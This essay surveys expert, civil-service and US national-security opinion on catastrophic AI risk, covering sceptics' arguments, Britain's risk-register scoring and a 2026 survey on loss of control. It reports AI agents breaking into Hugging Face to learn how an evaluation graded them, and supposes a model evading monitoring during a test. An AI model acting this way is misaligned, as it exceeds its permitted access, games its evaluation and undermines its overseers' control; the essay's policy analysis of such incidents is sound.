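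The objections were mostly practical. In response to the first argument, some researchers expected ordinary AI development to solve the problem, or testing to catch faults before release. Others pointed out that humans also have conflicting goals and that society copes. In response to the second, interviewees usually said that nobody would give an AI system an objective that led it to resist shutdown, and that people or other AI systems would be watching it. Seventeen interviewees were more concerned about people misusing AI, and 11 thought other large-scale risks were more dangerous.

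The interviews also complicate Field's explanation. Of the 55 researchers who accepted the first argument, 30 had never heard of "AI alignment", so they didn't need to know the literature to accept the reasoning. In a follow-up five to six months later, 51% of the 82 who replied said the interview had had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 15% had done something new at work because of it. An hour of conversation may therefore change beliefs more than five minutes of reading. But Gates had no comparison group and relied on people's own reports, and a "lasting effect" need not mean more concern. Learning about the subject probably does make some people more concerned, but neither project shows that ignorance is the main reason for scepticism.

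### AI as a normal technology

Some sceptics know the safety literature well. In April 2025 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology*, a long alternative to the catastrophic scenarios, with the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect AI to change a great deal. Narayanan told Mounk, in *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* (2026), that existential threats were among the "valid things to worry about", but that he expected AI's effects to take decades.

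The main argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) is that new AI capabilities take time to affect society. Developers have to turn a model into a product, people have to learn to use it, and organisations and laws have to adapt. A more capable model does little to speed up the later steps. Air traffic control, for example, still uses technology from the mid-20th century, even though the drawbacks of not replacing it are obvious. The guide also argues that harm comes from deploying AI, not from developing it, so governments have many opportunities to intervene.

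They also argue that even if an AI system has the wrong goals, people can control it by restricting what it has access to and watching what it does. In the 2025 guide, they wrote that this kind of control "doesn't even seem particularly hard" and requires no scientific breakthrough.

The best reply to the argument about slow adoption is that it doesn't apply to criminals. A hospital may take ten years to adopt an AI system, but a ransomware gang can start using one the day it is released. In May 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, that attackers can skip the slow process of organisational adoption. They were responding to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had discussed their thesis in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Thompson accepts their account of jobs, but thinks that AI's unforeseen dangers could justify stopping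 companies from selling some products.

Kapoor and Narayanan think such restrictions would achieve too little to justify their drawbacks. Controls on nuclear weapons work, to the extent they do, because bombs need enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best private ones. They would rather fund defences, such as finding software flaws in hospitals and power grids and screening orders for synthetic biology. The weakness of this approach is that it requires patient work by many public bodies, and they admit the US government does such work badly.

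Narayanan and Kapoor already assume that AI capabilities may keep improving quickly, so better test scores do not count against the adoption argument. This makes the argument hard to refute, but test results could contradict two of their predictions. They expect that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

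The agent incidents of 2026 are much more directly relevant to the argument about control. In the best-known case, hundreds of OpenAI agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face to find out how an evaluation was grading them. The developer was still testing the system, so the break-in did not depend on any outside organisation adopting it. The practical objections that Gates heard in 2022 also look weaker, because nobody had to give the agents an objective that called for a break-in, and human oversight did not prevent one. Still, the agents wanted information about their grades, which is an intermediate goal but not self-preservation.

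In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, published in September 2026, Narayanan and Kapoor maintain that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in. But they now describe control of AI agents as an unsolved problem that needs research, investment and changes in how companies are run, whereas they had earlier said it "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they still reject the view that better alignment alone would solve the problem.

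### Attention to present harms

Other critics think the risk of extinction gets too much attention. A legislature may pass only one significant AI law in a session. If that law deals with a superintelligence that may never exist, job applicants wrongly rejected by hiring software will have to wait years for a remedy. Their cases can be investigated now, whereas nobody can check whether a law has prevented extinction. Companies may also prefer to debate hypothetical future systems rather than their liability for current products.

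One of Field's respondents said the most pressing risk was "evil corporations using AI in unethical ways". Another feared slow damage from fake news, inequality and autonomous weapons more than a rogue machine. The UCL team made a similar case to policymakers when it reported its 3% figure for existential risk.

This argument, like the hypothetical minister's case for hospital reform, is about priority and does not depend on extinction being unlikely. Proof that talk of extinction crowds out other subjects would not show that extinction is less likely.

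The best reply is that the two concerns need not compete. A law requiring independent audits could catch both a biased hiring tool and a model that helps people build weapons, and public alarm about extinction might make such a law easier to pass. Determining whether one concern crowds out the other would require evidence from budgets, bills and news coverage, which opinion surveys like Field's don't provide.

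New capability results don't resolve this objection either. But the agent incidents blur the distinction between present harms and future risks, because a break-in at a real company is a present harm and also the kind of event that people worried about loss of control had warned about.

### Whether current methods can reach general intelligence

Many experts doubt that today's methods can lead to AGI. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought so, and safety researchers were the only one of the three main groups that leaned towards agreeing. In Gates's interviews, 21 researchers said AGI would never arrive, most often because they could not see progress so far leading to it.

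The strongest version of the argument is that large language models have broad knowledge but can't reason well enough to produce new knowledge, and that making them bigger will not fix this. One of Field's respondents made roughly this case, adding that the models have no motivations of their own. Another warned against extending trend lines, noting that if transistors kept shrinking at their historical rate, they would eventually be smaller than physics allows. If these critics are right, researchers who study how to control a superintelligence are preparing for a machine whose design nobody yet knows.

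Even if the critics are right about current methods, companies can develop new ones. A third respondent complained that people wrongly assume the warnings are only about language models. AI also doesn't have to be general to be dangerous. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* (2026), by two sceptics of extinction forecasts who claim no expertise in AI, accepts that software can do "terrible damage" without being autonomous or self-aware.

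The capability results of 2026 are more relevant to this argument than to the others. In May, Google claimed that a team of AI agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues found serious gaps in the account. The supposedly single prompt was many thousands of lines long, Google released neither the code nor the logs, and simple operating systems are common student projects with code available online. They still counted the result as further evidence that agents can work for very long periods on some tasks with little or no human help.

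Such results weaken the belief, held by some of Field's respondents, that systems built on language models cannot act as agents, but they don't settle whether the same methods lead to AGI. *At a glance*, a list of Narayanan and Kapoor's writing, includes an August 2026 essay whose title says that agents "can't yet do open-ended AI research", based on early evidence from two case studies. As "yet" implies, later models may not have this limit.

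### Why a divided field matters to officials

In Field's survey, 77% of AI experts thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% thought those risks were overstated. Lobbyists for and against an AI safety law can therefore each give legislators an accurate figure that supports their side. Each can also bring a distinguished professor who agrees with them, as happened when researchers publicly split over California's SB 1047.

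Most legislators can't judge the technical arguments themselves, so they may go by who employs the expert, what their party thinks or what their voters want, none of which is much evidence of how large the risk is. Averaging the experts' estimates doesn't help either, since the midpoint between LeCun's and Yampolskiy's is about 50%, which both of them would reject.

Disagreement among experts makes any decision easier to defend. Officials can cite LeCun to justify doing nothing or Hinton to justify strict rules. Those who distrust all estimates of existential risk can cite Narayanan and Kapoor, who argued in a July 2024 essay that such estimates are too unreliable to inform policy. But an unreliable estimate could be too low as easily as too high, so that argument alone doesn't justify doing nothing.

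A reviewer for Jotwell, an online law journal, expects the phrase "AI as normal technology" to catch on with policy specialists and be misinterpreted. The reviewer points out that the argument does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. A legislator who knows only the phrase could easily use it to oppose those laws too.

Disagreement among experts can't fully explain inaction, though. Kapoor and Narayanan say that they and people who expect superintelligence both support transparency rules, audits and legal protection for outside safety researchers. As of May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan had seen no concrete US federal action on any of the three.

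## Civil servants: interviews and national risk registers

Officials have limited time even for proposals that both sceptics and worried experts support, and civil servants do much of the early work of choosing among them. Two academics interviewed a small group of policymakers about catastrophic risk before ChatGPT existed, and Britain publishes the method its civil servants use to compare national dangers. Together, these sources show how a danger that many people accept as real can still rank low on a government's list, though neither measures how many officials worry about AI.

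### Sixteen interviews before ChatGPT

Nathan and Hyams (2021), in *Global policymakers and catastrophic risk*, interviewed 16 people between late 2019 and 2020. They looked for civil servants working for the UK government, the US Congress, the United Nations and the European Commission, but also included people from civil society groups and companies. Everyone's job involved the governance of AI or biotechnology, though not always their catastrophic risks.

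Nathan and Hyams recruited their first interviewees through trusted contacts and relevant organisations, then found others through those interviewees. This gave them access to some very senior policymakers, but it probably also favoured people who were already comfortable discussing catastrophes with academics. Nathan and Hyams accept that their study is too small to support general claims about policymakers.

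The interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. Interviewees described their work, the dangers they saw from technology over the next 50 to 100 years, how well current governance handled them, the obstacles to improving it, and the role the public and other interested groups should play. Nathan and Hyams used "global catastrophic risk" to mean hazards that could ruin or end humanity, a much higher threshold than the million deaths that Saeri and colleagues used. The questions were open-ended, so there is no median to compare with the 5% from AI researchers.

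Nathan and Hyams call their first theme "scepticism", by which they mean that interviewees doubted governments could cope with a catastrophe, not that one could happen. In late 2019, a government adviser predicted that the world would take pandemics seriously only after suffering one, just as the United States took terrorism seriously only after September 11. In early 2020, a UN health security official said that if a pandemic struck the next day, it would be too late to prepare.

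Interviewees gave several reasons for inaction:

- **Incentives.** Public health agencies struggle to get steady funding for emergencies, because governments treat each one as a freak event. International civil servants respond to their member states, the news cycle and rival agencies that want a bigger budget.
- **Attention.** A former government researcher compared lawmakers to "single parents with three jobs", who can't think beyond the next task.
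- **Language.** A health ministry that asks the treasury for "preparedness" money will be asked what that means and what return it brings, and there is no standard answer.
- **Competition.** States put their own citizens and strategic interests first, and a country that regulates alone may drive companies abroad.

Nathan and Hyams think some of this neglect is almost accidental. Catastrophic risk gets overlooked because everyone is busy, and a persistent official can sometimes correct that. One interviewee described persuading a senior congressional aide to change a few words in a directive, which led to significant spending on ethics research. The member of Congress reportedly neither cared about nor understood the issue, so a survey of legislators would have missed that priority. An individual official can do much less about competition between states and the pressure of elections.

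The study contains less about AI. One interviewee who had written AI policy was not sure what the response to a big international AI crisis would be. Another AI policymaker found it hard to have a meaningful conversation in very general terms. Nathan and Hyams noticed this preference for specific problems in several interviews. When they asked a British research official about future threats, for example, the official soon turned to lessons from COVID-19 about running research programmes.

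One interviewee had read theoretical work on artificial general intelligence and taken its warnings to decision-makers. This person said talk of global catastrophic risk "scares" senior leaders, and suggested "tail end risk mitigation" as a phrase closer to the language those leaders already used. Another hoped to be able to tell a four-star general about working on existential risk without being taken for a doomsday prepper.

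That worry about sounding foolish was still present in October 2025, when Ken McCallum, the head of Britain's domestic security service, MI5, raised the possibility of autonomous AI systems escaping human control. In the speech, quoted in a House of Lords Library briefing, he promised to choose his words carefully because of the risk of hype and said he was "not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios". He also said it would be reckless to ignore the potential for harm. The speech is evidence that one very senior civil servant now considers loss of control a proper subject for his organisation, though it can't show what civil servants in general think.

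### How a danger gets a score

Britain's National Risk Register is the public version of a classified document, the National Security Risk Assessment. The government published the latest edition on 14 July 2026. The register covers acute risks, which are distinct events that call for an emergency response, such as floods or terrorist attacks. The *National Risk Register* (2025) describes the method in most detail.

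Civil servants consult experts inside and outside government about which risks belong in the assessment. A department or other public body must then take responsibility for each risk and estimate its likelihood and impact.

The owner scores each risk, such as a pandemic or flooding, on its reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the event after officials have discarded highly unlikely variations. In the current scenario for a future pandemic, half the population falls ill.

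Next comes the chance of that scenario happening at least once within a fixed period. The period is five years for accidents and natural hazards, and two years for malicious acts, because those threats change faster. The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) gives these bands:

| Likelihood score | Chance within the period |
|---|---|
| 1 | Below 0.2% |
| 2 | 0.2–1% |
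| 3 | 1–5% |
| 4 | 5–25% |
| 5 | Above 25% |

Officials also score the impact from 1 to 5, after considering seven kinds of harm, including deaths, economic damage and disruption to essential services. Experts from industry, charities and universities challenge the figures. The impact and likelihood scores then place the risk on a grid, where planners can compare it with the other risks. A pandemic gets 5 for impact and 4 for likelihood.

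The top of the impact scale is low by the standards of people who worry about extinction. In the 2025 edition, any event that kills more than 1,000 people gets the maximum score for deaths, which is 5. Each step on the scale is about five times the one before. COVID-19 had killed about 211,000 people in Britain by January 2023, and would score 8 if the steps continued. An event that killed the whole British population would score 11. On the register's scale, both score 5. That makes little difference to someone planning hospital capacity, but it leaves out the main argument of the researcher in the earlier example, who ranked AI catastrophe first because of its worst outcomes.

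### Where AI appears

AI first appeared in the register in 2023, according to Tech Monitor. The government now classes it, like climate change and antimicrobial resistance, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term problem that wears down the economy, security or way of life. The grid does not include chronic risks.

Defence Online (2026) reports that the 2026 edition added seven risks, including cyber attacks on water and data infrastructure, a failure of digital systems and interference in democracy, but none is an AI catastrophe. AI appears as something that makes other dangers worse, for instance by automating cyber attacks and letting less skilled people launch them. Departments must also show how chronic risks, including AI, affect the acute risks they are responsible for.

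The UK Government examines AI separately in its *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, which covers 26 long-term risks. Officials used workshops and scenarios rather than giving the risks probabilities, on the ground that such scoring works less well for continuous, interconnected problems. The AI entry concentrates on the most capable models and discusses biased decisions, job losses, disinformation, fraud, cyber attacks, help with designing bioweapons and a possible arms race between countries. It mentions AI advancing faster than safety measures, but does not discuss loss of control.

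In February 2026 the Cabinet Office received a written parliamentary question about whether the next register would include loss of control. The minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the existing documents already covered AI as a chronic risk. He added that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology keeps its own AI risk register, which includes loss-of-control scenarios.

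His answer weakens one common explanation for inaction, that no department is responsible for the problem. In Britain the science department has taken it on, and since autumn 2023 has had a Central AI Risk Function that works with the AI Security Institute, the government's testing body. The explanation is plausible in principle, because the officials responsible for cyber attacks will consider AI-assisted hacking and those responsible for biological attacks will consider AI-assisted pathogens, but a system acting outside human direction isn't simply a worse version of either.

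A better complaint is that loss of control is on a departmental AI register instead of the national one. Officials can compare it with other AI risks there, but on the national register they would have to compare it with pandemics and power cuts. The government withholds some sensitive material from the public version, so the classified assessment may contain more, and outsiders can't be sure how officials rank the risk in private.

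### What a 5% chance by 2050 would score

Suppose officials did put an AI catastrophe on the grid, and took its likelihood to be 5% by 2050, a figure from a 2026 survey of US national security practitioners. Spread evenly over the 24 years from the start of 2027 to the end of 2050, 5% is about 0.21% a year, or 1.04% over five years, which is just enough for a likelihood score of 3. An estimate of 4.5% by 2050 would give 0.94% over five years and a score of 2.

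Many people who worry about AI would reject the assumption that the risk is spread evenly, because they expect the danger to grow as systems improve. If it does, less of the 5% falls in the next few years. The table also shows a simple version of this, in which the second year is twice as risky as the first, the third is three times as risky, and so on until 2050.

| Period assessed, from 2027 | Even spread | Score | Rising risk | Score |
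|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.42% | 2 | 0.05% | 1 |
| 5 years | 1.04% | 3 | 0.25% | 2 |
| 10 years | 2.1% | 3 | 0.92% | 2 |
| 24 years | 5% | 3 or 4 | 5% | 3 or 4 |

All of these figures assume a person who believes there is a 5% chance by 2050. That person could give the lowest possible likelihood score or one close to a pandemic's, depending on the period the score covers and when they expect the danger. Someone who expects most of the danger in the next few years would give higher near-term figures than those in either column.

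Whether officials assess a catastrophe over two years or five also depends on its type. A terrorist using AI to make a pathogen is a malicious threat, so officials would assess it over two years. They would presumably assess an accidental loss of control over five. If both had a 0.21% chance of happening each year, the accident would score 3 and the attack 2, even though they are equally likely in any given year.

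The decision to treat AI as a chronic risk explains the absence of AI catastrophe far better than the length of the assessment period does. Officials include risks with less than a 0.2% chance, so even the lowest figure in the table would not rule out AI catastrophe. An event that killed more than 1,000 people in Britain would get the top score for deaths, and with the even spread it would sit one column away from a pandemic.

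That decision makes sense for lost jobs or biased software, which build up over years. It is harder to defend for a sudden loss of control, which would be a distinct event needing an emergency response. Officials could reply that they have no credible scenario to score, and that expert estimates ranging from zero to 99% give them no basis for choosing a number. The Lords Library briefing says, more mildly, that uncertainty about the likelihood, nature and timing of such incidents makes things difficult for policymakers. But the register already uses lines on the grid to show how far each score might be wrong, and an AI entry could have very long ones.

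### Is the caution justified?

Scoring risks on a common scale forces people to make comparisons they would rather avoid. Every department can describe its own problem as urgent, and so can AI specialists. Once they all have to estimate the same kind of scenario over a stated period, a treasury official can ask why one risk deserves more money than another, and the risk's named owner has to defend the answer.

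The method also protects against fashion, since a bestselling book or a frightening news story may change what ministers talk about but shouldn't change a risk's score unless it contains new evidence. The government says outside review helps it avoid groupthink. It also plans for consequences that many emergencies share, such as mass casualties or the loss of essential services, so some of its preparations would be useful in an AI disaster that nobody had predicted. They would help much less with prevention, because a stockpile of medicine may save lives after an AI-assisted attack but can't stop a company from losing control of a model.

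Critics have better evidence on unprecedented events. Lord Arbuthnot, who chaired a parliamentary committee on risk planning, told the House of Lords in 2023 that officials had expected a coronavirus pandemic to kill up to 100 people. The government had ranked pandemics in its highest tier but had planned for influenza. This failure is stronger evidence of flawed scenarios than of a flawed ranking. It also shows that a high rank does not guarantee good preparation, so adding loss of control of AI to the register might achieve less than campaigners hope.

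The committee concluded in December 2021 that the system was deficient and too inflexible (UK Parliament, *Pandemic has exposed UK is vulnerable to variety of extreme risks*). In *Written evidence (RSK0092)*, Sam Hilton drew on twelve interviews with civil servants to argue that the national assessment did not sufficiently explore risks that are hard to estimate, or unlikely but high-impact risks. The interviews predate ChatGPT and concerned risk planning in general, but AI catastrophe fits both descriptions.

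In *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* (2023), Lord Rees, an astronomer who served on the committee, said that assessing likelihood over two years was not enough for threats that grow each year, such as engineered pandemics and massive cyber attacks. He suggested planning perhaps 20 years ahead. Lord Clement-Jones told the House of Lords that the system was biased against unlikely but very damaging events. He had joined the committee hoping it would tackle extreme risks from new technologies such as AI.

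Some of this criticism is now out of date. The UK Government lengthened the period for non-malicious risks to five years in the 2023 edition and opened the method to outside review. It has since added an unknown "disease X" to its pandemic planning and published the separate analysis of long-term risks. But the Hazards Forum, reporting on a workshop about national resilience, warns that dividing short-term from long-term risks can itself create weaknesses, because decisions made under immediate pressure can use up the reserves needed for a rare disaster.

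Officials now reassess risks more often, so a low score today may not stay low. How well this works for AI depends on how long safeguards take to build. In the rising-risk example, the five-year figure would not reach 1% until the mid-2030s. A government that waited for a score of 3 might still have time to train inspectors and pass a domestic law, but an international agreement could easily take longer.

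## US national security practitioners: the 2026 survey

Britain's risk register gives no likelihood for loss of control. In 2026 the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, asked 111 people with national security expertise to estimate one, and their median answer was a 33% chance within ten years. The question was one of more than 70 in a survey published on 2 September as *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026). Several of the results are easy to misread, and IST misreported two of them in its own press release.

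### Who answered

IST launched the project in October 2025 with funding from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI. That month, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. IST's stated policy is that supporters do not determine its conclusions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, advised on the questions, and two of the four authors work there.

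The team sent 350 invitations, mostly through professional networks, and asked participants to suggest other people. It offered $150 for a survey that took 30 to 50 minutes. Between 30 April and 15 July 2026, 111 people completed it, 16 of them in an interview. The response rate was 32%, about twice what AI Impacts got from AI researchers in 2023 and close to the 29% (86 of 299 people) in a 2023 survey of national security officials about intelligence support, described in The Cipher Brief.

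About 87% of IST's respondents work or have worked for the US government, for a median of ten years. Of those, 47% have served in the Defense Department, 36% in the State Department and 17% in Congress, mostly overlapping with other posts.

IST has not published how many of its 2026 respondents still work in government. In the 2023 survey, 28% of respondents were still serving. The split matters because serving officials can change policy, while former officials are freer to criticise it. Bridget Williams of the Forecasting Research Institute said that many of IST's respondents were still serving and that her organisation had found this group very hard to reach (Mauro, 2026, *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*). But the senior people IST mentioned in its publicity were "former Under Secretaries" and "retired flag officers".

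### Dates, control and catastrophe

The median best guess for the arrival of AGI was 2032, and 80% of respondents expected it by 2035. IST defined AGI-like systems as having human-level knowledge and intelligence in all domains. Respondents also gave dates by which they saw a 10% and a 90% chance of AGI. Nineteen of the 111, about one in six, put their dates in an impossible order, such as a 10% chance by 2035 and a 50% chance by 2032. Two had reversed their dates, and for the other 17, the team kept only the best guess. Because so many respondents had trouble with the format, small differences between respondents' probabilities don't mean much.

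The median probability that respondents gave for loss of control within 10 years was 33%. The middle half of the answers ran from 15% to 75%, so at least a quarter of respondents thought it much more likely than not, and at least half thought it less likely than not. This is the survey's most misquoted result. The Institute for Security and Technology's press release, *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (2026), says that "33% expected that scenario to occur within 10 years", which wrongly implies that a third of respondents expected it and the rest did not. At the launch event, the lead author, Mariami Tkeshelashvili, described respondents as "very confident" that it would happen, which doesn't fit a median of 33%. DiMolfetta's headline, *Dozens of current, former officials see at least a 10% chance humans* (2026), used a safer figure, since 87% of respondents gave a probability of 10% or more.

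It is also unclear how respondents understood the question. The press release describes AI operating beyond human control "with no way to regain it". Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe the question without those words, and their appendices do not include the questionnaire. An AI agent that operated beyond human control for a weekend before engineers shut it down would fit their description but not the press release's.

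IST defined a catastrophe as an event that kills at least 10 million people. About 40% of respondents saw at least a 5% chance of AI causing one by 2050, and 26% saw at least a 10% chance. The 5% used earlier to test the British scoring system comes from this question, though most respondents did not put the chance that high. A majority put the chance of AI causing human extinction within 50 years below 1%. AI researchers' median estimate was 5%, but their question also counted permanent disempowerment.

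Respondents generally thought loss of control much more likely than mass death. For example, a respondent who put the first at 33% and the second at 4% would imply that at most about one loss of control in eight leads to mass death. Such a respondent may be picturing a slow loss of control. Respondents to the open questions described people forgetting what they had handed over to AI and losing the skills to take it back, and 39% ranked humans gradually ceding agency among the top three threats to national security.

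Respondents most often chose adversarial misuse, such as a hostile state or terrorist group using AI to build biological or cyber weapons, with 72% placing it among their top three threats. Automated disinformation came next, at 51%. When IST launched the project, it complained that security leaders and AI researchers "aren't speaking the same language" about AI risk (Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Risk Barometer*). The two groups seem fairly close on this question, since malicious use was also the largest single category when University College London asked researchers for their greatest worry. Every respondent to the IST survey saw the options in the same order, so the 72% figure may be slightly inflated if misuse came early in the list.

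### What the 61% figure means

IST's most quoted result compares each respondent's estimate of the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 with the highest chance they thought society should accept in exchange for the economic and strategic benefits of leading in AI. Respondents gave both answers as ranges, such as 1% to 5%, and the team checked whether each person's estimate fell above, within or below the range they had set as a limit.

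Only 56 people gave a concrete answer to both questions. Many others said they were too uncertain to name a limit.

| Estimated risk compared with own limit | Share of the 56 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Higher range | 45% | 25 |
| Same range | 16% | 9 |
| Lower range | 39% | 22 |

The 61% combines the first two rows, a total of 34 people, or 31% of everyone who took the survey. The press release described them as "a majority of national security experts". Of the 56, 45% put the risk above their limit, and they were estimating the risk up to 2050. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues nevertheless write at one point that most respondents believe the risk "right now" exceeds their limit.

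The nine people in the middle row are hard to interpret. One of them might have meant a 2% risk and a 4% limit, which would put the risk well below the limit. The ranges also inflate the total. Anyone who chose the lowest range as their limit was counted as "at or above" it, whatever risk they estimated, because no estimate could fall in a lower range. Across the whole survey, 35% of respondents set their limit below 1%, apparently the lowest range offered. The 45% is therefore a better figure to quote than the 61%.

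A respondent whose risk estimate exceeds their own limit has not necessarily said that the United States should stop. Suppose a retired general puts the risk at 6% and his limit at 3%, which places him among the 45%, but he attributes five of those six percentage points to foreign systems. If the United States gave up the race, he would expect the risk to fall only to 5%, or even to rise because China would be ahead.

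The idea for the question came from Arthur Compton, a physicist who had to judge in 1942 whether the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Compton's colleagues could have avoided that danger by not testing the bomb, but no single government has that choice with AI. A survey question about how much risk is acceptable also can't measure what respondents would do about that risk.

Their policy answers were more moderate than the 61% suggests. Asked to weigh the speed of AI development against safety, 38% wanted a balance, 32% favoured safety and 29% favoured speed. Only 12% strongly prioritised safety. But just 10% wanted to prioritise highly autonomous, general-purpose systems, which the leading AI companies are trying to build.

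### Cyber, nuclear and biological specialists

Respondents could also answer optional sections on their own subjects. Only 42 people answered the section on cybersecurity, 42 the one on nuclear weapons and 25 the one on chemical and biological weapons. In the smallest group, each person's answer accounts for four percentage points.

In the cyber group, 81% expected AI to improve every defensive capability on the list, but 57% thought it would favour attackers in the near term. None was highly confident that operators could regain control of an AI system that had exceeded its limits in cyberspace, and 48% said this would depend entirely on how people had built and deployed the system.

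The press release states that 93% of this group favoured "mandatory regulations". That is the second error. The question asked which regulatory approach to AI cyber risks would be most effective, and the 93% adds together everyone who chose some kind of standard:

- 36% (15 people) chose federal baselines combined with rules for particular sectors.
- 31% (13 people) chose standards for particular sectors.
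- 26% (11 people) chose mandatory federal requirements across all sectors.

Some who chose the first two options probably also had binding rules in mind. But only 11 of the 42 picked the option described as mandatory, and someone who dislikes regulation could still say which kind would work best. A clearer sign of support is that 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach the most advanced cyber capabilities.

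Half of the nuclear group thought the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command and control outweighed the benefits, and 21% viewed integration positively. The group most feared an accident, such as a false warning that leads a president to launch during a crisis. On the main survey, 96% of respondents agreed that only humans should decide to use nuclear weapons, a position officials can take without giving anything up because it is close to existing US policy.

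In the chemical and biological group, 13 of the 25 thought AI favoured attackers and three thought it favoured defenders. A third said AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon, and another 37% expected it to within two or three years. At the launch event, Melissa Hopkins of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted the combined 70% as the share who thought AI already increased the risk. She was surprised by how much the respondents agreed, because she hears more doubt from people who build biological AI models or have worked in laboratories. Some respondents shared that doubt, and one argued that designing a pathogen matters far less than being able to grow, store and spread it.

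### Why private concern stays private

IST argues that a strong anonymous consensus for mandatory regulation "has not translated into broad public calls for the same". The cyber group's choices show a weaker consensus than IST describes. The lack of public calls is IST's own observation, since the published results don't cover whether respondents had spoken out or why they hadn't. But many respondents answered an open question about the biggest gap in the national security community's understanding of AI, and their answers suggest why an official might hesitate to speak out.

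Respondents complained of a "lack of technical expertise among senior officials" and of too few staff with the right skills. Without that expertise, officials depend on the companies selling AI systems to explain what the systems can do. One respondent called the policy community "poorly equipped to separate promotional hype from technical reality". Others said the government had underinvested in testing and had no independent way to verify how a model would behave before the military used it. Cybersecurity Dive pointed to the resulting risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry gains too much influence over the rules that govern it.

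A Pentagon official might hear that a new model tried to evade monitoring during a test. The company, which ran the test and holds the records, might tell her that the behaviour was rare and that engineers have fixed it, and nobody on her staff could repeat the test. It would be much safer for her to say nothing. If she warned Congress and the company turned out to be right, she would look foolish. If she relied on the company's own warnings, critics could accuse her of helping a large firm obtain rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow.

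This explains her caution but only partly justifies it, because an official who can't verify that a model is dangerous can't verify that it is safe either, and the government could refuse to buy what it cannot test. Respondents also distrusted company claims in both directions. Some thought officials were underestimating the pace of progress, while one complained that companies promise everything and then their models "fail drastically" in national security work. More independent testing would help settle both complaints. About three-quarters of respondents rated testing and evaluation an effective way to reduce catastrophic risk, the highest score for any measure, but they also thought the government was badly equipped to carry it out.

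Some of this may be changing. TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?* describes a 2026 executive order that gives the government access to advanced models before release. But the arrangement is voluntary, and access helps little without people who know what to test for.

Officials also have reasons for staying quiet that are unrelated to expertise. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", so a serving officer who publicly called for slower deployment would contradict written policy. Former officials can speak more freely. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, co-wrote a foreword urging the government and AI companies to build much stronger testing. IST could learn more by comparing its serving and former respondents. If both groups want regulation equally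 and are equally quiet, fear of losing their jobs can't be the main explanation for the silence.

Pessimism may also play a part. Respondents saw no process for turning a warning sign into a decision, and experts outside the sample have similar doubts. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, only 5% expected domestic institutions to keep up with AI, and more than 70% thought a serious accident was the most likely trigger for change. Someone who believes that has little reason to risk their reputation by campaigning before an accident happens.

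The simplest explanation is that these practitioners don't agree on what to ask for. Almost as many favored speed as favored safety, and the largest group was in the middle. In the open answers, one complained that leaders had focused too much on risk, while others wanted to put resources into arms control even if that meant weaker AI. Most wanted some form of safeguard, but it is hard to turn that general wish into a public demand for a particular law.

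### How far 111 people can stand for a profession

IST did not draw a random sample, and it acknowledges that it probably reached too many people who already considered AI an important policy issue. About 93% of respondents had engaged with AI policy, risk or strategy, and 85% worked on AI risks and opportunities in their jobs, whereas most soldiers, diplomats and intelligence analysts presumably do neither.

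A made-up example shows how much this could matter. Suppose that 90% of practitioners who work on AI policy, and 50% of those who don't, see at least a 10% chance of losing control of AI. A sample like IST's, with 93 people from the first group and seven from the second, would give 87%, the same as the real survey. But if only one practitioner in ten works on AI policy, the figure for the whole profession would be 54%. Nobody knows the real numbers. In the foreword, Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, say the sample size was meant to keep the group from being too biased in either direction, but a bigger sample recruited the same way would have the same problem.

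The survey is much better evidence about the smaller group of Americans whose work involves both AI and national security. They often draft threat assessments and brief decision-makers, so their views may matter more to policy than those of a typical officer. But the invitations went out through one think tank's contacts, and even within this group, people in other networks might have answered differently. All the respondents were based in the United States.

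The answers also predate the public disclosure of the loss-of-control incidents that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues discuss. Tkeshelashvili said these all happened after the survey closed on 15 July, but OpenAI's technical report dates the Hugging Face break-in to 11–13 July. Respondents could still hardly have taken it into account, because Hugging Face did not disclose it until the 16th. Tkeshelashvili is sure the incidents would have influenced the results, and they probably would have raised the loss-of-control estimates. How much would depend on the wording of the question. A respondent today could reasonably answer 100% if it required only that AI operate outside human control, because that has already happened. If it required that people be unable to regain control, the break-in would count as a warning, since OpenAI contained its agents afterwards.

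## US local and state officials: surveys and an experiment

Almost all the security practitioners in IST's survey had dealt with AI policy, but most elected officials in the United States have had far less reason to. Some of the best evidence on what these officials think comes from Hatz and colleagues, who surveyed local politicians once before ChatGPT's release, in spring 2022, and once after, in May and June 2023. The answers are more than three years old, so they show how opinion changed at the time but may not describe it today.

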